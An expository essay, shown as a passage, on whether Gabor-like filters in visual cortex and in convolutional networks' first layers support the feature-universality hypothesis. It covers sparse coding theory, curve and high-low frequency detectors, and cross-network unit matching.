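# Gabor filters in visual cortex and convolutional networks as evidence for feature universality

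## The universality claim and the cells and filters behind it

Feature universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks, and perhaps brains, come to represent the same properties of the world and compute them in similar ways. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either as the activity of one unit or as a direction in the combined activity of a layer. The hypothesis is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and its most familiar evidence comes from vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges and bars at particular orientations. Convolutional networks apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image, and after training on photographs, many of their first-layer units also respond to edges and bars at particular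 orientations. One formula, the Gabor function, describes both the cells and these units fairly well, even though engineers did not build it into the networks.

Hardly anyone disputes that match, but people disagree about how much we can infer from it about features more complicated than edges. The answer depends on details of the cells and the filters.

### Simple and complex cells

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it, together with the pattern there that drives it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered what V1 receptive fields look like partly by accident. In 1958 they were showing cats circular light and dark spots, a stimulus borrowed from Stephen Kuffler, and listening to the cells over a loudspeaker. The cells stayed silent. Then, hours into recording from a single cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it, and the cell started firing.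 *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel as saying that it "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a faint straight shadow across the cat's retina, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle, not to the dot.

In a 1962 paper, Hubel and Wiesel sorted orientation-selective cells in the cat's visual cortex into two classes. A simple cell responds to an edge or bar of one orientation at one position. Its receptive field is divided into elongated strips where light either excites or inhibits the cell, and an experimenter can use a map of these strips to predict roughly how the cell will respond to a new pattern. A complex cell also prefers one orientation but tolerates small shifts in position, so no such map predicts its behavior. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets its orientation preference from input cells whose round receptive fields lie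 in a row, and that a complex cell combines input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation.

Modelers have since written short formulas for both classes, and *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses the standard ones. An idealized simple cell is a Gabor filter whose negative outputs are set to zero. An idealized complex cell takes two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs, adds them and takes the square root. As a grating slides across the receptive field, one filter's output falls while the other's rises, so the complex cell's response stays nearly constant. The mouse cells described in the paper fit neither formula, because they tolerate shifts of the pattern in one part of their receptive field but require a fixed pattern in another.

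### The Gabor function

A Gabor filter is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian window, that is, a patch of stripes that fades out toward its edges. In two dimensions its value at a point is

G = exp(−(x′² + g²y′²) / (2s²)) · cos(2πx′/L + p)

where x′ and y′ are the image coordinates after a rotation by the filter's orientation, so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them. The window's width is s. The aspect ratio g sets its shape: at g = 1 the window is round, and below 1 it stretches along the stripes. L is the wavelength, the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The phase p slides the stripes under the window. At p = 0 a bright stripe sits in the center with dark flanks, which suits a bar, and at a quarter cycle one side is bright and the other dark, which suits an edge.

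The filter's response to an image is the sum of their point-by-point products. Suppose the window is round, with s = 4 pixels and L = 8 pixels, and the image is a grating with the same 8-pixel wavelength, positioned to give the strongest response. When the grating lines up with the filter, its bright stripes fall on the filter's positive stripes and its dark stripes on the negative ones, so the response is at its maximum. Tilting the grating by an angle t moves the stripes out of alignment toward the rim of the window. For a window at least this wide relative to its stripes, the response drops to very nearly exp(−(2πs/L)²(1 − cos t)) of the maximum. Here 2πs/L equals π. At 30 degrees the exponent is −π² × 0.134, or about −1.32, so the response is 27% of the maximum. At 90 degrees it is about one part in ten thousand.

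The ratio of s to L therefore controls how selective the filter is for orientation. If the window is doubled to 8 pixels, a 30-degree tilt reduces the response to half a percent of its peak. If the window is instead a tenth of the wavelength and p = 0, the filter is a round blob that responds to a grating at right angles more than 90% as strongly as to one at its preferred orientation. Because the Gabor family includes shapes that barely detect orientation, a good Gabor fit does not by itself make a cell an edge detector.

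Jones and Palmer (1987) ran the classic test of how well Gabor functions fit simple cells. They measured the cells' receptive fields in cats and searched, for each cell, for the Gabor function with the smallest squared error. The remaining error had no spatial structure, and they could not distinguish it statistically from random error. The number of cells was small by present standards; *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, a later modeling paper, replots 25 cat cells from their table.

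As a second check, perhaps the more convincing one, Jones and Palmer fitted Gabor functions separately to measurements of how each cell responded across orientations and spatial frequencies. Most of the parameters from the two sets of measurements agreed closely, as they should if the cell adds up its input linearly. They had no rigorous test of fit for the frequency data, but the residuals were small and unstructured everywhere. Residuals that look like noise mean that the Gabor function is good enough for data of that quality, though another function of much the same shape might fit as well. Jones and Palmer's own summary was restrained ("useful and reasonably accurate"), but they also read the fit as a sign that evolution had found an optimal way to sample images.

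Fifteen years later, a study of monkeys found a similar result. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, took 107 measurements in macaque V1, excluded 37 in which eye movements might have blurred the map, and found that Gabor functions described the remaining 70 reasonably well. But the distribution of receptive-field shapes differed somewhat from the cat's. Phases in the cat are uniform, whereas the macaque cells clustered at the two symmetric cases, bar-like and edge-like, and blob-like cells with little orientation selectivity were common. Two mammals can therefore share a functional form but differ in how their cells are distributed within it, which matters when comparing cortex with a convolutional network.

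### First-layer filters

A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network is a small grid of weights. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds the products, and usually sets a negative total to zero. It repeats this at every position. Apart from the repetition, an idealized simple cell does the same computation. Researchers can read the weights directly from a network, but in an animal they have to infer them from spikes.

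The best-known set of such filters belongs to AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet image classification competition. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels across three color channels. The filters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them only so that the network will correctly name the object in a photograph. After training, many look like striped patches at various orientations and wavelengths, much like Gabor functions. The rest are mostly blobs and soft edges of color. Krizhevsky and his colleagues split the network across two graphics processors, and the filters on one came out nearly colorless while those on the other were specialized for color. The same division appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

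Convolutional networks resemble V1 partly because their design drew on it. Kunihiko Fukushima modeled the layers of his neocognitron (1980), a forerunner of convolutional networks, on simple and complex cells, so the small local windows derive from Hubel and Wiesel's work. The stripes, however, emerge during training, and much theory about the statistics of natural images tries to explain why.

### The argument of *Zoom In*

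Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned this coincidence into a general hypothesis in *Zoom In*, an essay that set out a program for studying vision networks unit by unit. *Zoom In* presents three claims as deliberately speculative. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, small pieces of the network that people can also understand. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

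The case for universality starts from a premise presented as accepted across the field, that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising for the same ones to recur from model to model. If features recur in several layers, it would be natural for them to connect in the same ways, so that the circuits match as well. More tentatively, the argument suggests that biological networks might learn similar features too, if universality holds broadly among artificial ones.

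The argument extrapolates from the first layer to later ones, and some of its steps are weaker than others. It assumes that later layers have meaningful features, which many researchers doubted in 2020 and which Olah and colleagues spent most of the essay defending. They also reported units that respond to several unrelated things, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If networks combine features in single units like this, two networks could share every feature and still not match unit by unit. Olah and colleagues do not dwell on a further difficulty, which is that agreement between networks in the first layer is weak evidence of agreement in later ones. The first layer can do little with raw pixels except take weighted sums, so it has few useful options, while a layer ten steps up has far more.

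"Zoom In" describes its evidence for universality as "anecdotal". It reports that a couple of low-level features formed in AlexNet, InceptionV1 (a 2014 image classifier, and the model it examines most closely), InceptionV3 and residual networks, and also in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Its two illustrated examples are curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, units that respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and coarse pattern on the other. The paper leaves open whether such cases are "the exception or the rule".

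"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" does not rely on earlier studies that found correlated units in different networks, because correlated units can detect different features. A fur detector and a dog-body detector, for example, will fire on many of the same photographs. The paper instead proposes the slower approach of characterizing several features thoroughly, showing that the same features form in many models, and then showing that the weights between them have the same structure each time.

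They also named one result that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality: finding a feature in artificial networks that neuroscience doesn't know about, and then finding it in an animal. This is a good test because someone who finds edge detectors in a network already knows that V1 has them, and familiar features are easy to notice among thousands of units. A prediction made in advance avoids this bias. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

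A year later, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah put the point with less reserve, describing different networks as "literally learning the same weights". This cannot be exactly true, since the units are ordered differently in each network and the weights never match to the last digit. The sensible reading is that corresponding units have similar patterns of connection, though researchers had carefully examined only a few such cases by then.

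### Four claims under one name

"Universality" covers several claims, and evidence for a weak one often gets spent on a strong one.

The weakest version of the claim is that the same network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, learns the same features. AlexNet's recurring split between colorless and colored filters is a small piece of evidence for this at the first layer. If this version were generally false, there would be little point in considering stronger ones.

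A stronger claim is that the same features form even when the architecture or dataset changes. Most of the observations in *Zoom In* concern this claim. They cover a fair range of architectures, but all the architectures are convolutional and both datasets consist of photographs.

An even stronger claim is that features stay the same when the task changes. Training on Places365's scenes instead of ImageNet's objects is a weak test of this, because the network still sorts photographs into categories. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to pair images with captions, provides a stronger test. Olah told 80,000 Hours that its early layers contain much the same features as other vision models, which he took as further evidence for universality. But in its late layers his team found abstract units "very different from anything we'd seen before", such as one that responds to the color yellow, the written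 word "yellow" and the word "lemon". These units may support universality between people and CLIP, since neuroscientists have found cells that respond to both a particular celebrity's face and name, but they are evidence against a single set of features shared by all vision models.

The strongest form of the universality claim is that artificial and biological systems share features. An animal learns from moving scenes through two eyes, without labels and by a different learning rule from an artificial network's, so a match between them is less likely to come from shared engineering. Such a match is also difficult to establish, because nobody can directly read the weights of a cortex.

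Each of these claims can hold for the first layer and fail for the tenth. The Gabor match supports even the strongest of them, but only in the network's earliest layers.

### What depends on it

Olah and colleagues thought their research program could continue if universality proved false, but with different priorities. They compared that case to anatomy in a world where every species had entirely unrelated organs, and people would study only humans and a few domestic animals. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognize its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". The answer affects how much work it takes to check AI systems for dangerous behavior, because it determines whether understanding one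 model helps with understanding its successor.

The hypothesis is also used in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference at a distance, that the detail that does matter fits into a compact summary, and that a wide range of learning systems will converge on those summaries, which are also the concepts people use. Someone looking at a tree across a field needs to know its height and shape, but not the position of every cell. If the hypothesis is right, an advanced AI system should have internal concepts similar to ours, and it would be easier to direct the system toward the right ones. Features that recur across vision systems are a natural candidate for evidence of this convergence.

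Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the proposal in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They separated the claim that most cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that those abstractions are functions of information the world stores redundantly, in many places. They judged that Wentworth's theorems related to redundant information did not establish that learning systems converge, and that several central ideas still lacked precise definitions. The case for convergence therefore rests on observation. Gabor filters are a real example of convergence, but on a feature that one layer of weighted sums can compute. The concepts that matter for alignment, such as a person or what that person wants, take far more processing to compute from pixels.

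## Why theory and simulations produce Gabor-like filters

Gabor-like filters also emerge without a brain, object labels or a deep network. In several simulations from the 1990s, algorithms designed to describe images compactly learned such filters from a few photographs. Mathematics partly explains this result. The explanation matters for universality because most of it applies only to a layer that works directly on pixels.

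### Sparse coding

Sparse coding describes each image as a sum of a few elements drawn from a learned dictionary. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether this aim could account for the receptive fields of simple cells. Their algorithm minimizes the cost

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where I is a patch of an image, the φᵢ are the dictionary elements, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of element i in the patch. The squared term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the patch and the weighted sum of elements. S is a penalty on active coefficients, λ sets how much the penalty counts, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including log(1 + x²) and the absolute value of x, with qualitatively similar results.

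The penalty is lower for codes that concentrate activity in few elements. Suppose two codes describe a patch equally well, one with coefficients of 2 and 0 and the other with 1.41 and 1.41. The squares add up to 4 either way, but with σ = 1 the logarithmic penalty is 1.61 for the concentrated code and 2.20 for the even one.

For each patch, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize the objective function. It then adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining reconstruction error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random elements and trained on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the dictionary stopped changing. The vast majority of its elements were localized, oriented and selective for scale. Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves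 (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their length-to-width ratio averaged 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells.

To check that the algorithm wasn't biased toward such shapes, they also trained it on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images built from a few active pixels, and full-size gratings from images built from a few full-size gratings. So the local stripes come from the photographs, and the sparseness penalty only brings them out.

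In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (1997), Bell and Sejnowski got similar results with independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists other training objectives that have produced localized striped filters, including classification, predicting the next step of a sequence, and keeping outputs stable over time.

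### Why stripes, and why patches

Theory and simulations produce Gabor-like filters partly because the statistics of photographs barely change when the image shifts. Objects can appear anywhere in the frame, so the covariance of two pixels (how strongly their brightness varies together) depends mainly on the displacement between them rather than their position.

A ring of four pixels shows what follows from this. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with each neighbor and a covariance of 0.2 with the pixel opposite. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), one cycle of a wave, gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which is the same pattern scaled by 0.8. The faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) also comes back unchanged except for a factor of 0.2. In general, if c(x − x′) is the covariance of pixels at x and x′, then

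Σ c(x − x′) exp(ikx′) = C(k) exp(ikx)

where the sum runs over x′, exp(ikx) is a compact way of writing a sine and cosine pair, and C(k) is the power of the images at frequency k. Sinusoids are therefore the natural components of any collection of images with shift-symmetric statistics.

Principal component analysis finds the uncorrelated patterns that account for the most variance. Bell and Sejnowski point out that, with such statistics, these patterns are sinusoids that fill the entire patch, so they have a Gabor filter's stripes but not its window. When Olshausen and Field ran the analysis on photographs, most of the components looked nothing like any known cortical receptive field. The components looked the same when they used noise images with the same power at each frequency but random phases. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, so randomizing the phases destroys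 every edge. This didn't change the components because the analysis uses only covariance, which contains no information about edges.

Decorrelation alone does not explain why the filters are localized, because infinitely many sets of filters produce uncorrelated outputs. Bell and Sejnowski placed these sets between two extremes: principal components, which are precise in frequency but spread over the entire patch, and filters centered on single pixels, which are precise in position but respond to a broad range of frequencies. Independent component analysis produced filters between the two, probably because edges in photographs are local. A wave that fills the patch responds a little to nearly every edge in it, so describing one edge takes many waves at moderate strength. A small striped filter responds strongly to an edge along its stripes and weakly to most other things, so a few of them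 can describe an edge. This explanation is an intuition supported by simulations, and no theorem guarantees that sparseness produces exactly a Gabor function.

In *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022) worked out how a window changes sinusoids in a related problem, which uses the covariance of receptive fields instead of images. Without a window, a shift-symmetric covariance again has sinusoids as its components. Multiplying it by a Gaussian window turns them into Hermite wavelets, which are polynomials multiplied by a Gaussian. The simplest is a blob, the next has one bright and one dark lobe, and later ones have more lobes. The windowed model fitted 8,358 cells from mouse V1 far better than the model without a window, with a mismatch of 0.30 against 0.97 on a scale where zero is perfect. That gap mostly confirms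 that V1 receptive fields are local, especially as the researchers had centered every receptive field before fitting. The derivation is more useful because it gets from waves to lobed patches in one step.

A separate argument explains why the window might be Gaussian. No filter can be arbitrarily narrow in both position and frequency. If each width is measured as the standard deviation of the filter's squared magnitude, the product of the two widths is at least 1/(4π), or about 0.08. A filter with a Gaussian window reaches this minimum. The Gabor filter from the earlier example, with a window parameter of 4 pixels and a wavelength of 8 pixels, has a width of 2.8 pixels in position and 0.028 cycles per pixel in frequency, where its peak is at 0.125 cycles per pixel. Doubling the window halves the width in frequency. In 1985 John Daugman extended the argument to two dimensions, where the Gabor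 function also reaches the limit for orientation. The filter that reaches the minimum is a complex one that combines the bar-like and edge-like versions, and single cells only approximate it. The argument also gives a reason to want Gabor filters, but it doesn't explain why a learning process would find them.

### A theorem about networks

The derivation from image statistics leaves out what a network has to compute. To account for the stripes, Marchetti and colleagues started from the computation instead. They considered networks whose output doesn't change when a group of symmetries, such as shifts, acts on the input. For shifts along a ring of pixels, their proof runs roughly as follows.

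Shifting the image one way has the same effect on a weighted sum as shifting the weights the other way. If shifting the image doesn't change the output, the shifted weights must compute the same function as the original weights. In the models the proof covers, two sets of weights of equal size can compute the same function only if they differ by a phase factor, a complex number of magnitude one. So each one-pixel shift must multiply all the weights by a fixed phase factor, and the weights must return to their starting values after a full circuit of the ring. Only a sinusoid with a whole number of cycles around the ring meets both conditions.

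This is a universality result because it doesn't depend on the training data or the learning rule, but its scope is narrow. The weights have to be complex numbers, and Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover localized filters such as Gabors. In deep networks, the theorem constrains only the first layer's weights.

### A rival description

Neuroscientists don't all agree that the Gabor function is the right formula for simple cells. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (Lindeberg, 2025) models them with derivatives of Gaussians. The first derivative has one bright and one dark lobe, like an edge detector, and the second has a central lobe between two flanks of the opposite sign, like a bar detector.

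Lindeberg's reasons are geometric. An object's image stretches when an observer moves closer, skews when the observer views the object at a slant, and slides when the observer moves past it. Lindeberg requires the receptive fields to be covariant, which means that transforming the image and then computing the responses gives the same result as computing the responses and then transforming them. The visual system could then match responses to one object across different views. The theory predicts that simple cells vary along as many as seven parameters, including size, orientation, elongation and preferred speed.

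Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives look much alike when the filter has only two or three lobes, but they can respond differently to uniform light. A Gaussian derivative sums to zero, so it gives no response. A bar-like Gabor filter with a window a quarter as wide as its wavelength gives 29% of the response that the plain Gaussian window would give. The choice between the two formulas hardly matters for universality, since both describe a local oriented filter, but having such a similar alternative weakens arguments that rely on the Gabor function being uniquely optimal.

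### How much the training matters

If Gabor-like filters reflect basic properties of photographs, a network shouldn't need many photographs to learn them. Yuki Asano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training networks without labels on a single image, which they cropped, rotated and recolored into a large training set. The early layers were about as useful as those of networks trained on millions of images, but the deeper layers were not. Because a network can learn its first layer from so few photographs, agreement at that layer is weaker evidence for universality.

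Training on photographs doesn't guarantee Gabor filters either. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained small convolutional networks on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The first-layer filters were patches of opposing colors rather than oriented stripes. Leutenegger scored each filter by dividing the highest peak in its frequency spectrum by the spectrum's average, since clean stripes concentrate their energy at one frequency. Filters trained with backpropagation, the standard method, averaged 1.99, against 1.73 for the random filters of an untrained network. The two sets overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.45. Three other learning rules scored between 1.73 and 1.82.

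The score is crude, as Leutenegger notes, and the networks were tiny. But the network trained with backpropagation classified 75% of new images correctly, against 10% for guessing, so it learned the task reasonably well without the filters that every vision model supposedly learns. The random filters also looked like patches of opposing colors, which suggests that training barely changed how the first layer looked. AlexNet, which was trained on larger images and far more of them, did learn stripes. Nobody has determined which of these differences is responsible, but the premise of *Zoom In* needs a qualification about the size of the images, the network or the training set.

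### The mismatch with macaque cells

Comparing the whole population of simulated filters with a population of cells is a harder test of the simulations. Ringach made this comparison with his macaque recordings. He measured the length and width of each receptive field's window in units of the field's own wavelength. This shows how many stripes fit inside the window and doesn't depend on the field's overall size or orientation.

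Both sparse coding and independent component analysis produced filters with more stripes than the macaque cells had. Independent component analysis also produced filters of nearly one shape, differing only in position, orientation and scale. Neither method produced many filters resembling the macaque's blob-like cells. Sparse coding did match the sharply tuned macaque cells in favoring edge-like filters over bar-like ones.

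Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories, because their predictions depend on how the modeler prepares the images and which learning algorithm they use. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer supported this view in 2007 by changing the penalty. Their penalty limits how many units are active, whereas Olshausen and Field's limits the units' average activity. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports that Rehn and Sommer's version learned the full range of shapes in V1, from small blobs to long edge detectors, in quantitative agreement with the recordings.

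In these models, each connection changes according to information about many distant cells, which a real synapse probably can't get. Zylberberg and colleagues built a network of 1,536 spiking units, six times the number of input pixels, in which each connection changes only according to its current strength and the activity of the two cells it joins. After training on natural images, the network's receptive fields covered the range of shapes found in macaque visual cortex.

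These replies keep sparse coding possible as an account of V1, but they came after the mismatch was known, and covering the range of observed shapes is easier than matching how often each shape occurs. The comparison also left out many cells, because only 116 of the 250 macaque receptive fields gave usable Gabor fits, in some cases perhaps because the recording window cut them off. More importantly for universality, small changes to the penalty and the number of units changed the mix of filters. The term "Gabor-like" is loose enough to describe the filters despite those changes, which is partly why researchers report such filters so often.

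### Wiring and experience

Convolutional networks learn Gabor-like filters by training on images, but animals may have similar filters before they have seen anything. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1963 that cells in very young kittens with no experience of patterned light already preferred particular orientations.

The wiring between eye and cortex suggests how Gabor-like filters could arise. Some cells that carry signals from the retina respond when light increases (ON cells) and others when it decreases (OFF cells), each within a roughly round area. If a cortical cell combines an ON input with an OFF input slightly to one side, its receptive field has a bright lobe next to a dark one. Subtracting a Gaussian from a slightly displaced copy of itself gives almost exactly the shape of a Gaussian's first derivative, so the cell can detect edges without any learning from photographs.

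Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022), in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex*, found evidence for this kind of wiring. They imaged thousands of cells in mouse V1 and saw that ON and OFF cells cluster in separate regions, following an uneven distribution of ON and OFF signals across the visual field. A model in which each simple cell adds up a few nearby ON and OFF signals explained the variety of receptive fields in each neighborhood. The available inputs also limit which orientations a cell can prefer. For example, if no ON and OFF inputs in a neighborhood are displaced vertically, no cell there can prefer horizontal edges. These results support this wiring as a mechanism for orientation tuning, but they don't by themselves show that the tuning arises before the eyes open.

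Visual experience also affects receptive fields. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to six kinds of abnormal visual rearing. In every case, the models reproduced the changes that experimenters had seen in animals' receptive fields. Hunt and colleagues still described the cause of normal development as controversial. Activity in ferret V1 becomes less sparse as the animal develops, whereas sparse coding seems to predict the opposite. But Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that activity in some sparse coding models also becomes less sparse during training, so the ferret finding doesn't refute the theory.

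Perhaps evolution selected wiring that suits natural images, and experience then refines it. Image statistics would then explain the filters in both brains and networks, but through different processes. Alternatively, the wiring may produce oriented cells largely as a by-product of combining a few inputs with round receptive fields. We can't tell which explanation is right from the resemblance between the finished filters, and the second would make that resemblance weaker evidence that brains and networks learn in similar ways.

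### What the first-layer match can tell us

Here are three hypotheses about which features vision systems share. Under full universality, they converge on the same features at every depth. Under first-layer convergence, they share local oriented filters but differ in later layers. Under no convergence, even the first layers usually differ. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Probability before seeing the match | Probability of the match if true | Probability afterward |
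|---|---|---|---|
| Full universality | 20% | 95% | 28% |
| First-layer convergence only | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| No convergence | 30% | 5% | 2% |

The match is strong evidence against the hypothesis of no convergence, with a likelihood ratio of 95 to 5, or 19. Full universality becomes a little more probable because no convergence becomes much less probable. But the likelihood ratio between full universality and first-layer convergence is 95 to 95, or 1, so the odds between them stay at two to five, and finding Gabor filters in another hundred networks would not change them.

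The shift-symmetry argument, the limit on joint resolution and the theorem about invariant networks all concern weighted sums of the raw input, and they do not predict which features a tenth layer should compute. Someone who favors full universality could still argue that if the statistics of photographs shape the first layer, they might shape later layers too. Olshausen and Field reasonably asked whether the remaining statistical structure in images could explain cells further along the visual pathway.

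An observation would raise the odds of full universality if it were more likely under full universality than under first-layer convergence alone. Suppose researchers found the same curve-detecting units, built from the same earlier features, in many different networks. If this result had an 80% chance under full universality but only a 20% chance if convergence stopped at the first layer, its likelihood ratio would be 4, and it would shift the odds from 2:5 to 8:5.

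## Curve detectors and other shared features inside trained networks

Olah and colleagues found curve-detecting units in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. How strongly this supports feature universality depends on how sure we can be that the units detect curves, and on how the researchers looked for them.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best-studied family of curve detectors consists of ten units in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle of orientations, with a few gaps.

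One test starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make a unit respond more strongly, so the finished image shows what causes the unit to fire. For curve detectors, the result is always a curve, even when the procedure is set up to produce varied images.

This only shows what drives a unit hardest, so the team also looked at how one of the ten responded to ordinary photographs. It fires at about 11% of image positions, usually weakly. A team member sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The strong responses came from curves at the right orientation and the weak ones from a mixture of patches, so the unit is a reliable curve detector only when it fires strongly. Weighted by response strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of its output. Some of the rest was labeling error, because many patches marked as unrelated contained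 faint curves.

Artificial curves allowed finer control, and some produced responses 24 standard deviations above the unit's average. As a curve turns away from one unit's preferred orientation, that unit's response fades and the response of the unit tuned to the next orientation rises. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the experimenters rounded the corners. But the units are also fragile, because tiny changes in orientation or curvature could swing a response by several standard deviations.

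The weights show that the network builds these detectors mostly from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. The connection between two units is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When an early curve detector and a later one have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later unit responds when the early one fires at successive points along an arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc and suppress the response. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector. The line detectors are themselves built from Gabor filters, and later layers use the curve detectors to build units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

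In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building a replica of InceptionV1's curve detectors. They set about 50,000 weights by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred from the network without copying its weights. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade units responded to artificial curves much as the trained ones did, though they handled color and texture less well. The replica is strong evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves, but it doesn't show whether other networks detect them the same way.

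### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail meets coarse pattern, were more surprising than curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. They often fire where something in sharp focus, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, meets a blurred background. They also fire where the texture changes within one object, for example between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen.

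These units mostly don't inherit their orientation from earlier units that already have one. The strongest inputs to all fifteen detectors fall into the same two groups, one for fine texture and one for coarse, and only the arrangement of these inputs differs between detectors. The fine-texture group excites a detector from one side of its receptive field and inhibits it from the other, while the coarse-texture group does the reverse.

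To confirm the grouping, the researchers used a factorization that approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. It yielded one high-frequency component and one low-frequency component. On artificial textures, both components responded to frequency and were mostly insensitive to orientation. In mixed3b, the detectors mainly help to find object boundaries. Eight of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to them detect boundaries of some kind.

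### Counterparts in other networks

The same article shows similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, a residual network with fifty layers. All of them are between 29% and 33% of the way through their network. In AlexNet that is the second convolutional layer, whereas in ResNetV2-50 roughly a dozen layers come before these units, so their positions match only in relative depth.

The wiring also matched across networks. When the researchers factorized the weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a residual network, they again got one high-frequency and one low-frequency component. In InceptionV1 the connections pass through a narrow set of intermediate units, which alone might have produced the split, but the split also appeared in networks without that bottleneck. Two units can respond to the same photographs without having similar wiring, so this is better evidence of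 universality than similar responses are.

The sample of networks is small, and three of them belong to the Inception family. In an AlexNet trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet, the researchers found only "candidate" curve detectors, for three directions. They searched by eye for units similar to those they knew from InceptionV1. A layer can have hundreds of units, so a determined search will often find something similar. Starting from a random sample of units would have shown how often a feature fails to recur.

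The likelihood ratio of 4 in the earlier example was based on a 20% chance of finding matching curve circuits if convergence stopped at the first layer. If searching by eye raises that chance to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.6, and finding the circuits raises the odds of full universality from 2:5 to only about 3:5.

### Matching units by correlation

Five years before the curve detector work, Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared networks without choosing the features in advance in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, identical except for their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). Li and colleagues recorded every unit's responses to the ImageNet validation images and correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another.

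In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The threshold is lenient, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Most units beyond the second layer still had no match, even though this was the easiest test of universality, with the same architecture, data and task.

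One-to-one matching can miss some of what two networks share. One network might use six units to represent faces and another five, which leaves one unit without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A reasonable prediction took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. So in those layers, small groups of units in the two networks carry much the same information but divide it differently. From the third layer on, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. Their method might have failed, or the networks might really have differed.

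Correlation can also overstate how similar networks are, as Olah and colleagues warned with their example of fur and dog-body detectors. Researchers would have to show the networks a fur coat or a hairless dog to tell these detectors apart. Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which also measures nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same. But mutual information depends on the same photographs, so it can't distinguish a fur detector from a dog-body detector either.

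### From units to a continuous curve

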